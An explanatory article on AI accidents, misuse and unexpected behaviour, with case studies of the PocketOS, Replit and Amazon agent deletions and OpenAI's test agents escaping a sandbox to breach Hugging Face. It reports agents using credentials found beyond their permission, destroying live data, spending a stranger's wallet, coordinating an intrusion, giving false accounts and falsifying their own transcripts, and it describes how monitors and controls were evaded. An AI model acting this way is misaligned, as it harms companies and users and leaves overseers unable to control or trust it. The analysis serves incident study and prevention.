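# AI accidents, misuse and unexpected behaviour in business, infrastructure and national security

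## What accidents, misuse and unexpected behaviour mean

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm to people, property or services. These systems range from programs with a single job, such as spotting suspicious card payments, to large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and can write prose and working computer code. Businesses now let such models operate their software, armed forces use AI to help choose targets, and criminals and spies use it against companies and public bodies. The remedy depends on how the harm came about, so better passwords, for example, would not help a patient whose doctor trusted a faulty diagnosis program.

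An *AI accident* is unintended harm caused by a fault or error in an AI system, in its set-up, or in how people rely on it. For example, a diagnosis tool suggests the wrong treatment and the physician accepts it. This example comes from *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that develops common policy standards.

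*Misuse* is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A woman who fell for a fake Brad Pitt is the opening example in the OECD's article *From deepfake scams to biased AI*. (A deepfake is an image, voice or video of a real person that AI has fabricated.)

*Unexpected behaviour* means an AI system pursuing its task in ways that neither its developer nor its user asked for or wanted. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed six such cases. They included models that uploaded files to the internet to create citations, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). Such a file technically meets a request for sources, but the user surely wants ones that existed before the question.

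### Agents, sandboxes and credentials

Unexpected behaviour matters more than it did a few years ago because of AI agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or another program. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* similarly defines an agent as software that is built on a large language model and plans, decides and acts on its own.

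A person gives an AI agent a goal. The agent's model writes out a step, such as a command to run or a button to click, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes the next step, and the loop continues until it produces a final answer or hits a limit. If someone asks why a website is slow, a chatbot gives an explanation, but an agent may read the code, change a file and restart the server before replying. An agent's mistake may therefore take effect before anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually does harm only if a person acts on it.

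A sandbox is a computer environment isolated from other systems and the internet, where developers can let an agent try things without consequences outside. The isolation is often partial because many tasks need some outside resource, so operators permit a short list of addresses and block the rest. In October 2026 three US agencies (the standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber-defence agency CISA) published practices for testing powerful agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), they recommended such lists, a monitored gateway for the traffic, and machines that operators use once and discard. They also told operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The advice seems sound. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an OpenAI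 test in which an agent banned from using the web reached it through outside services and kept developing the method after the task was over.

A credential is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. A token is a long string of characters that a program presents instead of a typed password. The computer at the other end checks only the credential, so an agent that holds an employee's key can do whatever the employee can do. Agents need credentials to be of much use. Cybersecurity agencies from five countries warned in May 2026 guidance, reported by CyberScoop, that most organisations give agents far more access than they can safely monitor.

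An agent may also have access to do things it has no permission to do. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of an agent that compares offers for a purchasing department and may hold an account that can place orders, though nobody has asked it to order anything. A password check will not catch an order that the agent places anyway. This is part of why the five countries' agencies told organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency (quoted in the newsletter TinyFish, 2026).

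### How the categories overlap

On 26 June 2026 an OpenAI model under test came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not supplied, and used it to buy something the task required. According to Financiarul, the model's written reasoning included the question of permission, followed by some arguments for going ahead: the details were public, somebody would probably steal the money anyway, and the owner had presumably abandoned it. OpenAI identified the purchase only in September.

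The purchase was clearly unexpected behaviour. But if the wallet details really were public, someone had also been careless with a credential, and a test set-up that let a real payment go through was a weak safeguard. Removing any one of these factors (the model's choice, the owner's carelessness or the gap in the controls) would probably have prevented the purchase. It therefore had no single cause, although some places to intervene are better than others.

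Perset and colleagues' reporting form lists six possible links between an AI system and an incident, including direct cause, failure to act and human error, and people filling it in can select more than one. Some incidents are hard to attribute to a single system. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, give the example of Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination.

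### The 2021 warning about accidents

Concern about AI accidents predates the current generation of agents. An early example is *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Arnold and Toner accepted the then common fear of deliberate abuse, such as attacks by drone swarms, but thought unintended disasters were also urgent because governments, businesses and militaries were preparing to put fragile systems into critical roles. They sorted AI failures into three types, taken from DeepMind's safety team, and illustrated each with invented scenarios, most of them modelled on real events.

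A failure of *robustness* happens when unusual inputs make a system malfunction. AI systems are especially prone to this when conditions differ, even subtly, from those in the data they learned from, a problem researchers call distributional shift. In one scenario, a missile-defence system misclassifies a strange glare over the Bering Strait as a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders order a retaliatory strike.

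A failure of *specification* happens when the goal people give a system differs from the goal they had in mind. Arnold and Toner imagine a power company whose software earns large profits during a heat wave by ramping its plants up and down. The software follows its instructions, but they leave out wear on the turbines, so dozens of them break and the grid fails. Reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score on a task without doing what the score was meant to measure, is also a specification failure. In one real example, a boat in a video game learned to set itself on fire because doing so earned points.

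A failure of *assurance* means that people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Engineers can test older kinds of automation exhaustively or analyse them mathematically. Modern AI has too many possible states for that, so companies check a sample of its decisions, which shows them how the system performs on average but very little about extreme cases. People also stop watching the system closely. In the scenario for this type of failure, software that directs New York's ambulances suddenly sends them all to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, and one later explains that "we just figured the AI knew what it was doing." Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to trust an automated system's output more than the evidence warrants.

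The scenarios show only that such failures are conceivable. Arnold and Toner acknowledged this and listed the real harms they knew of, such as wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches. Most of these harms were smaller in scale than those in the scenarios.

### What the incident record added

By 2025 the record of incidents was much longer. For *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, also published by CSET, Hoffmann (2025) studied more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that relies on press reports, and looked for recurring patterns in how each harm unfolded. She identified six mechanisms, three for intentional harm and three for unintentional harm, and checked them against a random sample of 200 entries.

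The intentional mechanisms differ in who intends the harm. In *harm by design* it is the developer, as with apps that turn photographs of women into fake nudes. AI weapons and military targeting systems also belong here, although their use can be lawful. In *misuse* it is the user, as when members of the forum 4chan used a commercial voice generator to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. In *attacks on AI systems* it is an outsider who tampers with the system or gets round its safeguards, often to misuse it afterwards. It is often impossible to tell from outside whether somebody built a harmful tool or misused an existing one, so Hoffmann left 48 of her 200 sampled cases undecided between design and misuse.

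*AI failures* is the most familiar of the unintentional mechanisms and by far the most common, with 89 of the 200 cases. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set disabled people's home care hours mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and got the hours wrong for more than 19% of people in the programme. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to look.

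Hoffmann's other two mechanisms go beyond the 2021 brief. *Failures of human oversight* are cases in which a person was in place to catch the error and did not. The clearest example is from Britain, where a testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sat the English test for visa applicants on someone else's behalf. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate so high that everyone should have realised something was wrong with the software. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government cancelled visas and began deportations. Arnold and Toner had described this kind of deference to software as one part of assurance. Hoffmann makes it a separate mechanism, with causes that better software would not necessarily remove. For instance, some drivers got control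 back from their car's autopilot less than a second before impact.

*Integration harm* is damage that comes from putting a system into a particular setting, even though the system works as intended and nobody abuses it. Starbucks used a scheduling algorithm that matched shifts to expected customers, which gave its workers unpredictable hours and incomes. Chicago's police installed microphones that detect gunfire, and the alerts roughly doubled the number of dispatches for suspected gunfire, to about 70 a day. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911.

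Hoffmann's scheme fits one sort of event awkwardly. The agent that spent from a stranger's wallet did its task well and didn't malfunction in the ordinary sense. *AI failures* is broad enough to cover it, but Arnold and Toner's specification failure is probably a closer match. In October 2026 the three US agencies named such events "control incidents", which occur when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or the operator's means of oversight. (The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI.) National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident.

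The word "uninstructed" narrows that definition. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the definition excludes the event. That makes sense for a laboratory that wants to know what its model does unprompted, but less sense for the affected company, as a security executive complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* NIST may end up covering both kinds of event. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that, besides guidance on cyberattacks that involve AI systems, NIST is considering a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That comes close to the division into misuse, accident and unexpected behaviour.

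### Incident and hazard

Accidents, misuse and unexpected behaviour may or may not cause harm, and the OECD has separate terms for that distinction. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm can be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss.

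The definition of an incident is broad. "Use" includes misuse, and an organisation's financial losses count as harm to property, so a firm that loses its records has suffered an incident even if nobody is hurt. The most severe categories are serious incidents, which include deaths and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and disasters, which may exceed a community's ability to cope.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found an example of a hazard in tests it ran in July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs, agents working on a hacking exercise took unauthorised actions in the real world. One tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm, but the same conduct could have produced an incident if the maintainer had accepted the code. The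 testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for commercial products, as Eurasia Review stresses.

Definitions of an AI incident vary. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, while the EU's legal definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily consider serious, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

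### Sectors and cases

Commercial systems are those a company runs for its own business, such as its accounts, customer records and code. Infrastructure means services the public depends on. The OECD's reporting form lists energy, water, healthcare, transport, telecommunications and finance among others, so a bank can count as either commercial or infrastructure. The same list includes national defence, but it helps to treat national security separately, as the systems that armed forces, intelligence services and governments use for defence, together with whatever a foreign state spies on or attacks. One company's AI model can be used in all three sectors, so the maker of the AI does not determine the sector.

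Eight documented cases spread across these sectors as follows.

| | Accident | Misuse | Unexpected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial** | Coding agent deletes a company's live database | Criminals steal from a company with an AI-made video call | OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; AI models attack real targets in badly isolated tests |
| **Infrastructure** | Outages of November 2026, amid the repair of flaws that AI found | Intruders use commercial AI models against a water utility | |
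| **National security** | Strike on a school in Minab, with AI-supported targeting | State-backed group spies with an AI agent | |

Several of these cases could go in another category. The database deletion is also unexpected behaviour, because nobody asked for it. The badly isolated tests were partly a set-up accident. According to the TechRadar article, a misunderstanding with an outside partner left test machines at the AI company Anthropic on the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Minab is in the accident column on the assumption that nobody meant to hit a school, and Hoffmann accepts that a system built to do harm can fail and harm the wrong people.

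The two cells are empty because of the cases chosen. A TechRadar article lists Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms among the outside systems that laboratories' agents reached without authorisation in 2026.

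## A coding agent deletes a company's live database

PocketOS is a small American company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the company's live database, and the recent backups disappeared with it. Most of what the public knows comes from the founder, Jer Crane, who posted a long and angry account on X the next day. Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, gave its own version a few days later. Crane and Railway both had reputations to protect, and their accounts differ on some points.

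### Nine seconds

Software companies usually run at least two copies of their system. Customers use the live copy, called production, and engineers try out changes on a test copy, called staging, where a mistake should hurt nobody. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

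The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its key was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that Railway rents out. Engineers often wipe a test database and rebuild it with a fresh password, so the fix might have worked if the volume had held only test data.

Deleting a volume requires a token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services. Crane writes that the company had no idea it could also delete live data, and would never have stored it had they known. The agent sent one request with the token to Railway's API (the interface through which other programs give Railway commands). Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine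 seconds without requiring confirmation.

The deletion also erased the backups because, according to Crane, Railway kept them on the same volume as the data. He quotes Railway's documentation to support this. The newest backup PocketOS could still access was three months old.

### The weekend without records

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. Cooper replied that such a deletion should not be possible, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

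On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS had loaded the three-month-old backup, which got the software running again but lacked every booking and customer added since it was made. Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest firms were missing from the PocketOS database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

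Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, describes 30 hours of chaos, and the AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Crane used the 30-hour figure for the time since the deletion. His customers were already working again by then, though with large gaps in their data that lasted until Sunday. The disruption was therefore probably less complete than "outage" suggests, but it lasted longer than 30 hours.

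Crane and Cooper finally spoke on Sunday, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway could probably have spared the rental firms much of that weekend's disruption if the right person had looked at the problem on Friday.

### Why the safeguards failed

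PocketOS was not working without protection. Several safeguards existed on paper, and all but one of them failed.

| Safeguard | Why it did not prevent the loss |
|---|---|
| Written rules for the agent, from Cursor and from PocketOS | The agent received the rules and went ahead anyway |
| Cursor's advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy live systems | They did not stop the request; the reason is unknown |
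| Separate staging and live environments | The token worked in both |
| Railway tokens with narrower access | PocketOS's token covered its whole account |
| Confirmation and a 48-hour undo period in Railway's dashboard | The agent used an older API route that had neither |
| Regular backups | The same request deleted them, or at least put them out of reach |
| Railway's offsite copies for disasters | These survived, but for two days nobody used them |

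Crane and Railway disagree about the tokens. Crane claims that every Railway token gives its holder complete control, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, lists several levels of access, from a whole account down to one environment of one project. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which level to pick, and that the easiest path gave a token more access than the job required.

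The narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, though. Most of Railway's levels limit where a token works, but Crane also complained about what it can do there. The token was for managing web addresses, presumably for the live service, so one that worked only in the live environment could still have deleted the live volume. To prevent that, PocketOS needed a token that could only change addresses. Abdelwahab mentions such specific permissions only for outside apps that a user signs into through Railway.

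Their accounts of the backups also differ. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, which suggests they may still have existed. He adds that Railway keeps separate offsite copies whether or not a customer sets up backups. He doesn't make clear whether Railway used the backups or the offsite copies for the recovery.

Some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society. He meant that PocketOS had never intended the agent to use that token. But an agent that can read files can use any key it finds in them, so in practice PocketOS had given it access to the token, though not permission to use it.

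### Instructions and enforced limits

The written rules failed for a different reason from the others. A model receives a rule such as "ask before you delete anything" as text. Cursor puts its rules in a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's request, and PocketOS had added its own rules for the project. The model produces its next step from all the text it has at that point, including the rules, the task, the error message and any files it has opened. The rules make some steps much less likely but can't make any step impossible.

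An enforced limit works outside the model. If the token had worked only for web addresses, Railway's computers would have refused the deletion no matter what the model wrote or why. Crane calls system prompts advisory and wants limits enforced in the token system and the API. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* likewise advises companies to treat written rules as guidance and rely on the underlying architecture for control.

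The rules also had gaps. The rule the agent later quoted forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user requests them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. A sensible person would see that the rule's purpose also covers the volume, but relying on the reader to make that inference is weak protection against an irreversible action.

Instructions are still useful. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that it sometimes took risky steps without asking, and that better prompting fixed some of this in coding work, but not when the model operated a computer through its screen. Instructions can also cover situations that no engineer foresaw, whereas somebody has to think of an enforced limit beforehand.

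Enforced limits can also be badly designed. Railway's system enforced its rule, but the rule let any holder of that token delete everything. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to restrict an agent to reading until a person approves its plan. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee admitted that there was a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits.

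Railway now steers customers towards a dedicated connection for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of actions. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim seems too strong. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safer routes because it found a powerful token on the user's machine, and an agent with the new connection could do the same if it found such a token.

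### What the "confession" is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not checked this or read Railway's documentation, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane published the reply, calling it a written confession, and most of the press coverage repeated it.

The agent's reply is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model writes an explanation as it writes everything else, by continuing the text so far. Here, that text included a record of the deletion and the owner's question about why the agent had done it. An apology listing broken rules was a very likely continuation, whether or not those rules, or any guess about staging, had influenced the deletion. Futurism also cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself.

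Abdelwahab confirms the request, the token the agent found on the user's machine, and the lack of any instruction to delete the database. The guess about staging is plausible, since a deletion confined to staging would have been fairly harmless, but only the agent's reply supports it.

Evidence from before the event is more useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published in February, describes trials of the model by the company's own staff. In one trial, somebody asked it to submit a code change on GitHub, but it was not logged in. It searched for an access token, found one that it knew belonged to a different user, and used it without asking. In another, it used a Slack token that it found on the computer to post a message from its user's account. So the model already tended to use credentials it found when it got stuck, and Anthropic had published this about two months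 before the deletion.

The evidence on deletion is more mixed. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 less likely than earlier models to take directly destructive actions, though its staff saw some. In one case, a program the model had started seemed to be broken, and the model shut down all of the user's programs on that system. Anthropic changed its coding tool, Claude Code, to reduce such behaviour, but PocketOS was using Cursor, so the changes may not have helped it.

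### Replit, July 2025

Agents destroyed live data both before and after this incident. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

The best-known earlier case involved Replit, a company whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent and had declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing in the live system is supposed to change. Fortune reported that the agent ran commands anyway and deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent, with nothing technical to enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat, and the company began automatically separating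 customers' test databases from their live ones.

This case also shows that an agent's account of events can be false. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he tried and recovered the data. According to SFist (2025), Replit attributed the agent's statement to "hallucination", the usual term for false statements that a model presents as fact. The agent also wrote that it had deleted the database because it panicked when its queries came back empty. There is no good reason to trust that explanation more than the false claim about the rollback.

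The Stack suggested that Lemkin should have read the manual, since Replit offered a one-click restore. That's a fair point about the lasting damage, but it doesn't excuse a tool that could change live data during a freeze. Masad himself called the deletion unacceptable. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statements.

### Amazon, December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in mid-December 2025 that involved its own coding agent, Kiro. The main press account, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, relies on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". One system was down for 13 hours. AWS normally requires a second person to approve such changes, but nobody did so here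 because the company treated the tool as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions.

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the outage. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

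These accounts are mostly compatible. Amazon does not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment. The excessive permissions explain why Kiro could delete it, but not why it tried to solve the problem that way. Amazon is right that a person or a script with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But an ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone wrote it to do so, while an agent can come up with the idea itself. The dispute over whether to call this human error or AI error recurs in other cases.

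Amazon employees told the Financial Times that an AI tool had also been involved in a second, earlier disruption. Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So a second event does seem to have happened, and the dispute is about which part of the company it affected.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's website and app. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that somebody removed the reference before the meeting the document was for. Amazon maintains that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. An outsider can't settle this, but the removal of the reference is a reason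 not to take Amazon's public wording as the whole story.

### Permissions, confirmation and backups

The first practical step is to limit what a stray token allows. Companies can restrict each token to one environment and one kind of action, and avoid leaving long-lived tokens in files that an agent can read. These measures would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent's reasons.

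Crane wants services to require confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and he suggests methods such as typing the volume's name, a text message or an email. Typing the name would do little, because an agent could do it too. A message to a person's phone is better as long as the agent has no access to the phone. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

Confirmation takes time, however, and people switch it off. Nolan describes the engineer Alexey Grigorev, whose Claude Code agent erased a live website and years of course data after a set-up mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev wrote that he had removed the safety checks himself when he let the agent both make and carry out the changes. A delay before deletion is less disruptive. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, including those made through the API, so people have two days to notice a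 mistake.

The last protection is a backup that the agent's credentials can't reach. SecureWorld recommends separate storage, and ideally a separate account or a different vendor. Companies should also practise restoring from it, because Grigorev needed help from AWS support to get his data back, and Crane learned only after two days that his could be recovered.

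## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers behind Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They took credentials and copied private code. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could hack, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI realised that they were its own.

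Two reports from 26 August 2026 supply most of the evidence. OpenAI wrote one, and three outsiders wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### What ExploitGym measures

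The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) dates the paper that introduced it to 11 May 2026. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack and bring back a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, the agent may use only the specified flaw, and any other method counts as a failure.

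OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model, to decide what safeguards it needs. Its commercial products have classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI switched them off for the test because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and blocking requests would have made the models look less capable than they were. That reasoning is sound, but without the classifiers, containment depended almost entirely on the sandbox.

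The sandbox had no direct internet connection. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it through JFrog's Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory downloaded software packages from the internet and stored them. Many agents used the same copy of Artifactory with the same credential, so one agent could leave something there that another could find.

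OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had trained it to persist with long tasks and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public.

### The first notes, May to July

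The agents started leaving each other notes during training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on Google Drive files that the agent couldn't open without internet access. The agent kept trying, and left a file in Artifactory during a failed attempt to reach the internet through it. On 12 May another agent was missing a file of protein data and put a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day other agents found such notes and began adding their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them the credential.

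By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get online, partly with information from the notes. At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed or failed to act on several early signals, including this one.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run used a different flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but the staff may have found the hacking less alarming because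 the run was a hacking test.

The run continued, and on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. This time the responders found that somebody had administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, replaced it with a fresh copy, withdrew the shared credential, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, believing it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

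OpenAI had fixed the flaw, but the internal model had trained during the weeks when the notes and internet access were available, and it retained that training. OpenAI also concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the message board or why it mattered. The staff who handled the 27 June alert had already identified it. OpenAI therefore had the information it needed, but that information had apparently not reached the people who decided whether to restart.

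### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

Agents got online again on 8 July, through another weakness in Artifactory, and started a new message board the same day. A few hours after the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. When they came across the board, many agents wrote excited remarks in their reasoning, such as "We've found other agents!"

One agent noticed a dataset on Hugging Face that might be useful but was open only to approved users, and posted a request for credentials on the board. On 10 July another agent found 14 working access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and posted them there.

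Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that people upload. Early on 11 July an agent exploited a flaw in that processing and obtained files from a server, including Hugging Face's own credentials. A second agent did the same and posted instructions, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of a single server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

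At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. The other agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. One of them concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face's own AI tools had flagged the attack, and the company had informed law enforcement, but it did not know which model the attacker was using. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack records with leading commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2,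 a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network, where agents had taken control of part of the research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in, so the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

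OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that read the agents' written reasoning. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But an alert did reach a person on 27 June, and the run continued. So it is at least as important that OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

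### The damage

The agents ran commands on 41 of the live servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster (a group of machines that software manages as a unit). OpenAI describes at least some of this access as read-only. In a second cluster they started a program with high privileges. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. According to The Record, Hugging Face later counted 17,600 actions by the attacker between 9 and 13 July and said the attacker spent more than two and a half days inside its systems.

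Users seem to have escaped serious harm. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or apps on its site, or with the software it distributes. One agent proposed a change to the company's private source code under a harmless-sounding label, but the change never became part of the product. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the affected machines and replace many credentials.

The incident also affected four other services, though less severely. In a July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter one account on each. The agents used one of these accounts as a staging post for the attack and another to store data.

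OpenAI then began a wider review of what its agents had done. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for more, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that these warnings were sent by 26 September. Most of these organisations were probably not victims of the Hugging Face operation, which OpenAI still considers the most serious case it has found.

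### How the investigators counted

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

They worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had cut up to fit. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had posted them. They found the exact action that posted 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more.

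The test was worth doing because an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI, turned out to cover only about 30% of the activity. OpenAI supplied the fuller set for the third visit, when the investigators first discovered that agents had falsified some of the records.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such falsifications, where the recorded command or result differs from what happened on the computer. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to find. The investigators believe their search missed some cases.

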